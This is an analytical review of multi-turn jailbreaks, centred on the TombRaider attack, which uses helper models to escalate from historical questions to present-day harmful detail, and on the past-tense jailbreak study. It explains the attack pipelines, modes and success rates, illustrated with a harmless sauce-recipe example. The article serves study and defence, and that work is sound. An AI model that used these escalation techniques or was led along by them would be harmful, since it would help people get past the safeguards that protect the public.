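# Multi-turn role-play jailbreaks that move from history to present-day harm, and why refusal training misses them

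## Refusal training, and what changes when a request is spread over a conversation

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks fit into a single message, but a multi-turn jailbreak spreads the forbidden request over several messages, each of which can look acceptable alone. Some multi-turn jailbreaks begin with questions about what people did long ago, then ask for more detail, and finally ask what would work today. *TombRaider* (Ding, Ding et al., 2025) automated this pattern with two helper models, one that supplies historical context and one that sharpens the questions. Such attacks have worked on models that reliably refuse the same request when a user makes it directly, partly because of how developers teach refusal.

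### How developers teach a model to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text in a large and varied collection of writing. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples that show how an assistant should behave. In refusal training, some of those examples pair a harmful request with a refusal.

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a written answer. For a request x and a target answer y of n tokens (words or pieces of words), training lowers the quantity

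L = − Σ log π(y_i | x, y_1 … y_(i−1)), summed over i = 1 to n,

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after the request and the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula mentions safety. It is the same for a soup recipe and for a refusal, so whatever the model learns about harm has to come from the choice of examples. A few can go a long way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which sets out this formula, cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a training set with about 5% refusals was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

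The chip maker NVIDIA published a fuller recipe in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on one of its open models. The company took unsafe prompts from four existing datasets, two covering harmful content and two covering common jailbreak techniques, and balanced them with safe prompts. It wrapped the unsafe prompts in instructions that steer towards a suitable refusal, and filtered the results with a safety classifier. Prompts about self-harm, for instance, lead to answers that mention helplines.

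Next comes preference training, in which each request has two answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. For a harmful request, NVIDIA's chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is harmful. The developers obtained the harmful answers from other models, with jailbreak templates or by simply asking. For a harmless request, the chosen answer is a normal reply and the rejected one is a needless refusal. These pairs are meant to limit over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. All the pairs are used to train a reward model, which scores answers, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that score well.

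No dataset can list every harmful request, so refusal training depends on the model generalising from its examples to new wordings. Those examples can be narrow. The training set in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, has 400 single requests and no conversations, and its preferred answers are refusals with a median length of 14 words. The paper still tests its models on conversations, and states that the link between the single requests and the conversations is an assumption.

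Even good training examples can teach a model to react to the wording of a request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to wording that models come to associate with refusal during training. Words such as "inject" and "drop" can sound dangerous in a safety dataset, though they are ordinary in database work. Harmless-sounding wording can cause the opposite error. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a technical question about pyrotechnics, both asking for the same information. The model refused the version with the more suspicious wording and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise. They attribute this to refusal training, which they say concentrates on a prompt's apparent intent and teaches too little about which outputs are unsafe.

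*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and preference training in three open models, and found that the training method changed how the model computes a refusal internally. No method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving the behaviour easy to correct.

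### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of why refusal training fails. It proposes two types of failure and uses them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models.

Competing objectives arise because a chat model has learned several things that can conflict: to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions, and to refuse harmful requests. One of their attacks told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless, so training favours following it. Once the phrase is in place, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation. GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer to 22% of 32 harmful prompts under this attack. When the researchers replaced the agreeing phrase with a plain greeting the figure fell to 6%, close to the 3% for the unaltered prompts,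 which is decent evidence that the phrase itself did the work. (Claude v1.3 resisted this particular attack completely.)

Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and act on some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a way of writing text as letters and digits that computers use to transmit data. A Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of the prompts with GPT-4 but only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not understand the encoded text. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix the problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

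Combinations of attacks worked best. For each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the attacks the researchers tried succeeded on each model. Their explanation is less certain than the results, because they could not inspect either model's training data and had only indirect confirmation of their two hypotheses. They also left the effect of multi-round conversations an open question.

Both ideas extend to conversations about history. Pretraining data is full of history, while refusal examples mostly look like present-day requests, and models refuse some harmful questions less often when they are phrased in the past tense. In a long, cooperative exchange, the model's tendency to give a consistent next answer may also conflict with its training to refuse. The 2023 experiments did not test these hypotheses about multi-turn attacks.

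### What a conversation adds

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, give a compact definition of the multi-turn setting. Call the model under attack the target model, M. A turn is one user message plus the reply to it. At turn t the attacker sends a message q_t, and the target answers it in the light of the conversation history H_(t−1), which holds all earlier messages and replies:

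r_t = M(q_t | H_(t−1))

The new pair then joins the history:

H_t = H_(t−1) ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}

The conversation history is empty before the first turn. In this setting, the attacker sees only the model's replies and has no access to its parameters or hidden instructions.

A conversation differs from a single message in two ways. The target model's earlier answers become part of its input, so a fact or framing it supplied at turn 1 is still there at turn 4. The attacker can also read each answer before writing the next question, and so can change approach whenever the model refuses.

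As a harmless example, suppose a restaurant's assistant is instructed to keep the family's sauce recipe secret. It politely refuses a customer who asks for the recipe. Another customer asks what the founder, a grandmother, bought at the market for her sauce in the 1950s, and the assistant lists tomatoes, anchovies and a smoked pepper from her village. The customer then asks how she spent a morning at the stove, and learns how much of each ingredient she used, when she added it and how long she cooked it. Finally, the customer mentions that shops no longer sell that pepper and asks what a cook would use now. The restaurant would be happy to answer any one of these questions, but the three answers together tell the customer how to make the sauce today.

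On its own, the last message is a question about a substitute for a pepper, and it completes the recipe only in combination with H_2. The forbidden answer is spread across all three replies, so the last reply alone is not the recipe. A safety check that reads only the latest message or the latest reply therefore has very little evidence to use, whereas a conversation-level check reads the whole dialogue, which contains the full recipe. The sauce is an imperfect stand-in because an instruction protects it, while fine-tuning protects against most of the harms that jailbreak researchers study. The example shows how acceptable parts can form an unacceptable whole, but not how often a trained model will supply those parts.

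*SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, reports that methods trained on single requests lost over 40% of their safety when tested on conversations instead of single turns. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024) finds that innocent-looking prompts related in meaning to harmful content can get past safety training, and attributes this to training data that covers too little of the material related to each harmful topic.

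Some developers now include multi-turn conversations in their safety training data. The data described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mixes direct harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and harmless prompts that resemble them. The developers built it in rounds, each time attacking the newest version of the model and adding the successful attacks to the next round's data. Some examples are multi-turn, but the training applies only to the final turn of each, so the model learns to respond well at the end of a bad conversation but gets no direct practice in noticing at turn 2 that the conversation is heading toward harm.

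### Three meanings of "role"

Papers on these attacks use the word "role" for three quite different things.

A *claimed role* is one that users claim for themselves, such as teacher or investigator, to give a respectable reason for asking a question. In the sauce example, the customer might claim to be writing a history of the restaurant.

A *played role* is a character that the user asks the target model to adopt. The best-known case is a widely shared ChatGPT jailbreak that gives dense instructions for playing a character named DAN. Wei and colleagues classify it as a case of competing objectives because it makes instruction-following conflict with refusal.

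A *pipeline role* is a job within the attacker's own software. TombRaider's two helpers, the Inspector and the Attacker, are both instances of GPT-4o. Together they produce the next question, and the target receives only the finished question.

Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and even refused a harmless control question when it was phrased as role-play. Training of this kind teaches a model to refuse when the prompt shows a role being played, so it doesn't help when the only roles are pipeline roles, which the target model never sees.

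### Attack success rate and the judge

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate. They take a list of harmful goals, allow a fixed number of attempts at each, and count the goals for which at least one answer passes as a successful jailbreak:

attack success rate = goals with at least one success ÷ all goals

If an attack succeeds on 30 goals out of 50, its success rate is 60%, even if most individual attempts failed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts matters. If each independent attempt has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts give a chance of about 60%, though the attack itself is no better. The number of attempts allowed is harder to define in a multi-turn attack, because it depends on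 the number of turns, retries of a single turn and fresh starts.

Measuring an attack's success also requires a judge, which is the person, model or rule that decides whether an answer counts. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) defines success as a judge's score that reaches a set threshold within the permitted number of turns. It separates the judge from a deployed system's safety monitor. This distinction is useful because the judge is given the attacker's goal and measures the outcome for the researchers, while a monitor has to infer the goal from whatever part of the conversation it can read.

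The crudest way to judge an attack is to search the answer for a list of refusal phrases and count it as a success if none appear. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open models with attacks that translate harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the phrase list, but in only 2.7% by a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of 50 answers examined from one target, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which explains much of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between judges does not by itself show which one is wrong, but here the phrase list was plainly counting non-answers as successes.

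### Refusing less and helping more are different results

The scoring instructions for that stricter judge come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with no content. To test the formula, they had five people rate answers produced under 17 jailbreak methods, 1,361 answers in all. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, against 0.01 for StrongREJECT. The phrase search even tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues found a reason for this: techniques that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse.

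Many published success rates therefore measure only whether the model refused. Wei and colleagues explicitly counted any on-topic answer as a success, without grading its quality or accuracy, because they were studying the refusal mechanism. Such results are good evidence that refusal training failed, but weak evidence of how dangerous the answers are.

Ding and colleagues object to counting every non-refusal as a jailbreak, and they note that historical knowledge may be too outdated to cause harm. The grandmother's recipe from the 1950s is detailed and true, yet nobody can cook from it while the pepper is unobtainable. StrongREJECT might still give such an answer a high score, since an exact account of an obsolete method can be both specific and convincing. OpenAI's newer safety policy comes closer to the right test. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the policy mainly considers whether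 an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, although the model should still refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm. For an attack that moves from the past to the present, a judge would have to apply that test to what the final turns add to the historical account.

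## TombRaider: an inspector supplies history and an attacker escalates

Ding and colleagues presented TombRaider in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. They observe that the history in pretraining text includes detailed accounts of crimes and other harmful acts. A model will probably refuse an openly malicious question about these acts, and the information may be too old to harm anybody now. TombRaider avoids the refusal by opening with questions that a history student might ask, then steers the conversation towards the present to get information that is still harmful.

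The person running the software supplies a single keyword and chooses a target. Other language models write the questions.

### Two helper models and a target

Ding and colleagues describe each round in three steps. In round n, the Inspector I takes the keyword k and the target's earlier answers H_(n−1), and produces some historical context h_n. The Attacker A turns this context into a question p_n, and the target T gives an answer r_n:

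h_n = I(k, H_(n−1))

p_n = A(h_n)

r_n = T(p_n)

The loop ends when an answer counts as harmful or when the rounds run out. In the experiments the limit was five.

The paper's workflow diagram and appendix divide the work a little differently. In both, the Inspector writes only the opening question, which goes straight to the target. From the second round on, the Attacker uses the target's latest answer to write a more specific question, while the Inspector checks whether each answer makes sense. After each answer, the human user decides whether the attack has succeeded. The appendix is probably closer to what the researchers ran, because it includes the helpers' actual instructions.

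The Inspector's check is needed because language models sometimes invent people and events. If the target makes up a historical figure in round one, every later question builds on a fiction, and the final answer may be worthless even if the target complies. *Indiana Jones* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, was more careful about this. It used a similar design, with models called Victim, Suspect and Checker, but had weaker targets produce several lists of historical examples and kept only the items that the lists shared.

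The Inspector runs at temperature zero, so the model chooses its most likely wording each time, and the Attacker runs at default settings. Ding and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-v3 in both roles and found it about as effective, though they give no figures. When the target is GPT-4o, the same model is both attacker and target.

### The sauce recipe, round by round

For example, the target could be the restaurant assistant from the previous section, which is instructed to keep the family's sauce recipe secret. The user enters the keyword "sauce".

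In round one, the Inspector asks which cooks in the restaurant's history were known for their sauces. The assistant names the founder, her brother and a chef from the 1970s. The Inspector finds the list plausible. It would have rejected the list if it had included a famous footballer.

In round two, the Attacker takes over. It picks the founder from the list and asks how she made the sauce people remember her for. The assistant describes her morning at the stove, with the tomatoes, anchovies and smoked pepper from her village. The Inspector again finds nothing odd. The user sees that the recipe still depends on a pepper no shop sells, and lets the software continue.

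In round three, the Attacker moves from past to present by asking how the founder's method would work in a kitchen today. Suppose the assistant replies that a different dried pepper gives a similar taste, but doesn't say how much to use. The Attacker then uses rounds four and five to ask for the missing details, in this case the amount of the new pepper and when to add it.

For the first two answers, the assistant only has to recall an account of the founder's morning that it has learned. The third answer names a modern substitute that no such account includes, so the assistant has to work it out from what it knows about peppers in general. In a real attack, most of the added danger would come from this kind of adaptation, because the historical information can often be found in any library.

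### History, art and debate

TombRaider has three modes, which use the same loop with different openings. In the figures mode, the conversation starts with a historical person and moves towards whether that person's methods would still work. In the art mode, it starts with a known book, painting or performance, and the attacker asks the target to reinterpret the work for the present. In the debate mode, the target defends a harmful position as an intellectual exercise, and the attacker later presses it for practical detail. The software picks a mode to suit the keyword.

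In the restaurant example, the art mode might begin with a novel with a cooking scene based on the founder, and the debate mode with the claim that family recipes belong to the public. Unlike the other two modes, the debate mode requires the target to argue a position it may not hold. That is a form of role-play, which safety training had already taught some 2023 models to refuse. The figures mode requires only facts and analysis.

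Ding and colleagues report results by category of harm, not by mode, so their tables don't show how much of the success came from history and how much from art or debate. They also have no comparison conversation that escalates just as gradually without a historical or artistic setting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the setting from that of gradual escalation. A separate line of work, which put single requests into the past tense, gives better evidence on the effect of historical framing alone.

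The paper contrasts TombRaider with attacks that disguise what the user wants. It says TombRaider "does not conceal intent" and draws out knowledge that the model already has. This is true of the questions' wording, which uses no code, translation or trick formatting. It is hard to accept for the whole conversation, because the paper also describes the third round as steering the model under the guise of academic inquiry, and a user who opened with the real goal would presumably get the refusal that the attack is designed to avoid.

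### Why a true answer about the past is not enough

Ding and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it could cause real harm in today's society. A non-refusal is not enough, nor is an answer that could only have caused harm in the past. Their conversations therefore continue after the target has given a full historical account.

There are good reasons for both parts of the standard. Souly and colleagues show a reply that agrees to break the rules but offers no information. Two older automatic graders rated it as fully jailbroken. TombRaider's standard would exclude both that reply and the founder's unusable 1950s recipe.

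A standard of this kind depends on the judgement of the people applying it. Two reviewers labelled the answers as harmful or not harmful, but they did not score how much an answer would help someone, or separate what the last rounds added from what the first two had already supplied. In the sauce example, a reviewer could mark the third answer as harmful because the conversation as a whole now contains a recipe, or because the third answer itself names the missing pepper, and the label would be the same in both cases.

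### Six models and twelve categories

Ding and colleagues attacked six models of 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-v3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They sorted the harms into twelve categories:

- illegal activity, physical harm, pornography, hate speech, economic harm, malware and fraud;
- financial advice, health consultation, legal opinion, political lobbying and government decisions.

The split into two lines does not come from TombRaider, but it matters below. TombRaider leaves out leaks of private data because the attack draws on general knowledge the model learned in training, and a model asked for someone's personal details mostly makes them up.

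For each category, TombRaider reports the share of attempts that had succeeded by the end of round three and by the end of round five. Each model's overall rate is the plain average of its twelve round-five figures, and the first column of the table gives the same average for round three. The last two columns give the overall rates when the target's prompt also contained one of two defences, explained later in this section.

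| Target model | By round three | By round five | With self-reminder | With in-context defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 98.9% | 63.4% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 90% | 100% | 86.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 24% | 100% | 62.3% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 76% | 94.1% | 58.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93% | 100% | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 97% | 100% | 82.2% | 79.0% |

These rates are very high, but they rest on small samples. Nearly every category figure is a multiple of one fifteenth (such as 46.7%, 53.3% and 86.7%), which suggests about fifteen conversations per category. In the earlier preprint, Ding and colleagues used at least three keywords per category and held at least five separate conversations per keyword, which would give a minimum of fifteen. The figures for illegal activity fit twenty-one conversations better, and one figure for DeepSeek-v3 fits neither number.

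Fifteen successes out of fifteen are compatible with a true rate of about 80%. Even that calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, which they are not, because each category seems to contain only about three topics. A perfect score for fraud shows that the attack worked on the few kinds of fraud the researchers tried, but it is weaker evidence about the many other kinds.

The counting method is a strength of the paper, though. Many studies count a goal as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds, but TombRaider counts each conversation separately, so repeating a keyword five times could not inflate the rate. The attack gets repeated chances only within a conversation, where any one of up to five answers can qualify.

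### What rounds four and five add

Those repeated chances may explain the attack's success, with escalation adding nothing. The clearest evidence on this comes from DeepSeek-v3, which had complied in about 24% of conversations by round three and in all of them by round five. In the illegal activity category, it went from none to all.

If every round had the same independent chance of success, a 24% success rate after three rounds would imply about 36% after five. If success were possible only from round three onwards, when the questions reach the present, each of those rounds would have a 24% chance and the total after round five would be about 55%. The reported figure is 100%, so repetition alone can't explain the increase. The obvious candidates for what made the later rounds more effective are the more specific questions and the growing history, but the paper does not separate their effects.

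DeepSeek-v3, however, had more room to change than the other five models. The attack had already succeeded against those five in at least three quarters of conversations by round three, which left little room for an increase. DeepSeek-v3 is also the only model missing from the January preprint, and the published figures for the other five match the preprint's. Ding and colleagues must have added it later, so a change in how they ran or judged the test might explain part of the difference.

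Extra rounds did not always help the attacker. Llama 3.2 was jailbroken in 53.3% of conversations about physical harm by round three, and the figure was the same at round five. GPT-4o's rate on health questions also stayed at 86.7%. In the remaining conversations in these categories, the attack still failed after two more rounds, so even models that were nearly always jailbroken could refuse in the middle of a cooperative conversation. The paper does not examine what was different about the conversations where the attack failed.

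### Which categories were hard to begin with

The paper gives no success rate for direct requests. Ding and colleagues say that models typically reject unsafe questions asked plainly, but without a measured baseline readers cannot tell how much the attack added. This matters most for the second line of categories above, where models may answer some direct requests. People ask chatbots for financial, medical and legal advice every day, and the paper's government category covers any information or recommendation relevant to a government's decisions. Souly and colleagues criticize older test sets for the same problem, citing a request to review a lease, which models answer without any jailbreak. They built their own test from requests that the major providers forbid and the providers' models refuse.

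TombRaider compares its attack with MM-SafetyBench, which it describes as a set of mostly single-turn, static prompts. On the four open models, those prompts succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases for the five advice and politics categories, but in only 29% to 40% for hate speech and 10% to 22% for economic harm. If a static prompt gets an answer nearly every time, the models probably offer little resistance in that category.

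Removing the five doubtful categories does not change the main result much. On the remaining seven, GPT-4o's round-five rate rises to 100% and Llama 3.2's falls to about 90%. So the high scores do not depend on easy questions in the five doubtful categories. The more serious doubt concerns what the reviewers accepted as harmful in the other seven.

A second test used AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. TombRaider succeeded on 86.9% to 91.9% of them, depending on the model, with no figure for DeepSeek-v3. Ding and colleagues attribute the lower rates to AdvBench's use of full sentences, because TombRaider was built to start from keywords. This result is useful because they did not choose the topics themselves. But AdvBench is quite repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its requests ask for bomb-making instructions.

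### Who decided that an answer was harmful

Ding and colleagues call the two reviewers experts, and their ethics statement adds that all annotators were researchers on the project. The reviewers followed a common protocol and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of answers on which they agreed, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction is important when most answers have the same label. If nine answers in ten were harmful, two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. A kappa of 0.85 would then require agreement on about 97% of answers.

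That is strong agreement, and it suggests that the two reviewers understood the standard in the same way. It cannot show that outsiders would have applied the same standard. Both reviewers belonged to the team whose attack they were judging, and the paper does not mention hiding from them which method had produced an answer. Kappa is also undefined when both reviewers use a single label for all the answers, since P_e is then 1. The 0.85 must therefore come from a pool that includes unsuccessful answers, perhaps from earlier rounds, but the paper does not describe the pool.

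The sample conversation is the paper's only direct evidence of what counted as a jailbreak. Its keyword concerns bank robbery, and the target is GPT-4o. In round one the target lists famous robbers, and in round two it explains why one robber of the 1930s succeeded. In round three it compares bank security then and now, describes modern penalties and police methods, and concludes that such robberies have become much less feasible. It comes closest to giving advice in a general remark that online crime now offers more money at less risk. The sample then ends with a note that the model is jailbroken.

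This is a weak success by TombRaider's own standard. The answer concerns the present, but most of it explains why the old methods no longer work, and a reader would find similar material in a newspaper feature. In the restaurant example, the assistant would reply in round three that modern kitchens are different and few people cook like the founder any more, which isn't enough information to make the sauce.

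In the preprint, Ding and colleagues include the same third answer but do not call it a jailbreak, and they end the sample with an offer to continue to a fourth round. Yet the round-three figures for GPT-4o are identical in both versions, so a reader cannot tell whether answers like this one counted as jailbreaks. Ding and colleagues also label the same detailed GPT-4o results as English in the January version and Chinese in the November version. This mistake matters less because they report nearly identical results for the two languages.

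One sample doesn't show that most of the successes were empty, since illustrations in published papers are often mild on purpose. But the authors have published no set of answers scored by independent judges, so it remains uncertain how much practical help the answers gave. The figures are therefore best read as the rate at which a model kept cooperating until its answers reached the present.

### Against other attacks, and against two defences

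TombRaider had higher success rates than all four rival methods on every model where they were compared. On GPT-4o it reached 98.9%, against 61.6% for the multi-turn attack Red Queen, 26.1% for DeepInception, which uses nested fiction, and 8.6% for PAIR. The gaps are large enough that the ranking may well be right, but the comparison was uneven. PAIR's 0.5% rate for physical harm on Llama 3.2 requires at least 180 or so attempts, while TombRaider's rates seem to come from about fifteen conversations. Two of the rivals also have no results in some categories, so the attacks evidently did not all run on the same list of requests.

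PAIR may also not have run as its designers intended. Ding and colleagues describe it as a fixed-template method that does not adapt, whereas Nguyen and colleagues ran it as a search in which a second model refines the prompt over several iterations. Nguyen and colleagues also show that changing the number of answers each attack can collect and the number of separate searches can reverse such comparisons. On one open model, these changes took a rewriting attack from 32 percentage points ahead of DeepInception to 50 behind.

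The TombRaider paper next adds two defences that work by inserting text into the prompt. A self-reminder tells the model to answer responsibly. An in-context defence places demonstrations of good behaviour before the conversation. Neither changes the model's training or uses a separate program that could block an answer.

With a defence in place, TombRaider's success rates ranged from 55.4% to 93.0%. The defences did help. A self-reminder adds only a little text, yet it cut the rate on GPT-4o by about 35 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain why the demonstrations worked much better than the reminder on Claude 3.5 but less well on GPT-4o. The paper's tables swap the results of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 for three of the four rival attacks, so TombRaider's own figures for these two models could be swapped too.

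TombRaider holds up better than its rivals under these defences, but by a smaller margin than Ding and colleagues imply in their introduction. They say there that rival attacks typically fall below 10%, but in their results only PAIR does, on four of the six models, and it was already below 10% on those four with no defence. Red Queen kept between 18.7% and 44.9%.

A reminder to behave responsibly is also poorly suited to stopping this attack. It may help the model recognise a bad request, but TombRaider is built so that each request looks fairly reasonable. The restaurant's assistant could take its duty of secrecy very seriously and still see no harm in a question about peppers. The obvious defence to try is a check on the whole conversation. The TombRaider paper recommends work in that direction but does not test such a check.

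### The target had been told what kind of conversation to expect

Chat models accept a system prompt, which contains instructions that apply to the whole conversation and that models usually prioritize over a user's message. The paper's printed instructions for the art mode include a system prompt that describes the target model as a helpful assistant taking part in a discussion of history and art. Ding and colleagues state elsewhere that they evaluated all models in their default configurations without external modification, which is true of the models' parameters but doesn't account for this system prompt.

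Whether a person can write the system prompt depends on how they reach the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the system prompt as a field in the request, so whoever sends the request fills it in. Someone typing into a finished chat application can't access that field, because the company running the application has already written the instructions. The attacker in the published experiment therefore has a programmer's access. This is realistic, since such access is easy to buy, but it makes the attacker more powerful than an ordinary chatbot user or the attacker in the usual multi-turn setting, who controls only the user's messages.

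The instruction is mild and may have made little difference, but the experiment has no run without it for comparison. It gives the target an innocent explanation for everything that follows, before the first question arrives. In the restaurant example, it would be as if the manager had told the assistant that morning to expect a food historian.

### Removing the reference to earlier answers

TombRaider's later questions explicitly refer to the target's earlier answers. Ding and colleagues explain in the preprint that they had noticed models rarely refuse questions about their own answers. To test whether these references mattered, they ran the attack again without them (an ablation).

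| Target model | Refused | Hallucinated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 63.0% | 120.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 49.1% | 55.8% | 104.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 53.6% | 57.4% | 111.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 79.8% | 12.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 21.7% | 87.6% | 109.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 25.3% | 84.6% | 109.9% |

Reviewers judged hallucination by searching the web for an answer's content, and they counted the answer as invented if they found nothing relevant. This test is rough because a search can miss true but obscure facts or find pages that repeat a falsehood.

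For five of the six models, the refusal and hallucination rates add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be non-overlapping shares of the same answers. Perhaps a conversation counted toward both rates when the target refused in one round and invented something in another, or perhaps the hallucination rate covers only the answers that were not refusals. The paper does not explain the totals or report how often the weakened attack still worked, and the two readings would lead to quite different estimates of that success rate.

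Ding and colleagues describe the refusal rates as significantly higher than under the full attack, though their table doesn't give refusal rates for the full attack. The comparison is still believable for most models. The full attack succeeded in 98.9% of conversations with GPT-4o, so the model can hardly have refused to the end in half of them. Ding and colleagues conclude that a coherent conversation, rather than clever disguise, is central to the attack.

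The ablation supports a narrower claim. It removed the words that point to earlier answers but left the answers themselves in the conversation, where the target could still read them. Removing those words also made the questions vaguer. If a customer asks "What would a cook use instead?" without mentioning the sauce, an assistant might well guess wrongly. Some of the hallucinations could come from this confusion. A stricter test would keep every question clear and complete, and compare answers with and without the earlier conversation.

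The refusals are harder to attribute to confusion, and they fit the preprint's explanation fairly well. When a question is framed as a follow-up to the model's own words, refusing it would mean treating the previous answer as a mistake. The experiment does not examine the models' internals, so this remains a guess about why they complied.

### Are the safeguards "stateless"?

Ding and colleagues conclude from these results that current safety mechanisms are "predominantly stateless and optimized for isolated queries", and that TombRaider exploits their lack of memory and context tracking. A stateless system keeps no record of earlier exchanges and treats every request as new.

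The description fits the service through which programmers reach a model. Anthropic states that its programming interface is stateless by default, so the programmer must resend the full conversation with each new message, and the model reads all of it. (A newer optional feature can store the conversation for a short time.) The TombRaider attack also included the earlier conversation in each prompt. TombRaider estimates that a round produces about 600 tokens and that the history in the prompt typically reached about 3,000. Its formula r_n = T(p_n) leaves this history out, but the attack could not refer back to earlier answers without it.

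So the target could still use the earlier rounds. Three thousand tokens is also a small part of the 128,000 that GPT-4o could read and the 200,000 that Claude 3.5 could, so those two models are unlikely to have lost access to the early rounds. In these models, the same network processes the conversation and produces refusals, and in the ablation, weakening the link to earlier answers seems to have made them refuse more. If the safeguards had ignored the history, that change should have made little difference. The earlier answers were therefore making the models less likely to refuse.

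The word "stateless" would accurately describe a separate filter that reads one message at a time, but the paper does not report testing one. The second half of the diagnosis is more convincing, because training mostly on single requests does little to teach models to treat a series of harmless questions as a warning.

The distinction affects what a developer should do, because a system with no memory needs access to the conversation, whereas these models already have it and need to learn what to look for. Ding and colleagues recommend awareness of the dialogue's history, which fits either diagnosis. They also recommend separate modules to screen a model's inputs and outputs, which they expect to be effective but resource-intensive. Finally, they suggest labelling harmful knowledge during pretraining, so that a model could learn to treat some facts only as historical background and never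 use them to fulfil a request. They tested none of these ideas. Labels would have particular difficulty with the step from past to present, because a developer could mark every account of the founder's sauce and the assistant might still work out the right substitute from an ordinary article about peppers.

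## The past-tense experiment: why a question about history is refused less often

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested historical framing without TombRaider's gradual escalation. They put harmful requests into the past tense, sent each one as a single message, and counted how often models answered. They used no software that adapted to the target's replies, and no claimed job or played character.

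### One message, up to twenty wordings

The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories such as malware, fraud and harassment. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each request into a question about the past. In the restaurant example, "Give me the recipe for the family's sauce" might become "How did the family make its sauce in the 2020s?" GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each request up to 20 times. The rewording model and the target both ran at a temperature of one, so the questions and answers varied between attempts.

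These questions could be about the very recent past, since the instructions for GPT-3.5 Turbo included examples set in the 2020s. An answer could therefore still be useful today, unlike the founder's 1950s recipe, which calls for an unobtainable pepper.

Three judges scored the answers. GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 10 for how fully they carried out the harmful request. Llama-3 70B marked an answer as unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details that addressed the request. The third judge was a rule that checked for refusal phrases. The table gives success rates for eight models.

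| Target model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 70B judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
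| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |

Llama 3 looks the most robust, but the researchers gave it a system prompt with an instruction to avoid harmful answers, while the other models ran with their default prompts. R2D2 had extra training against GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request, but that training did little against a change of tense.

With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GCG strings from earlier work succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. The success rate of past-tense questions, by contrast, rose from 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 65% on GPT-4o. OpenAI seems to have made GPT-4o resistant to the known attack without making it more robust in general.

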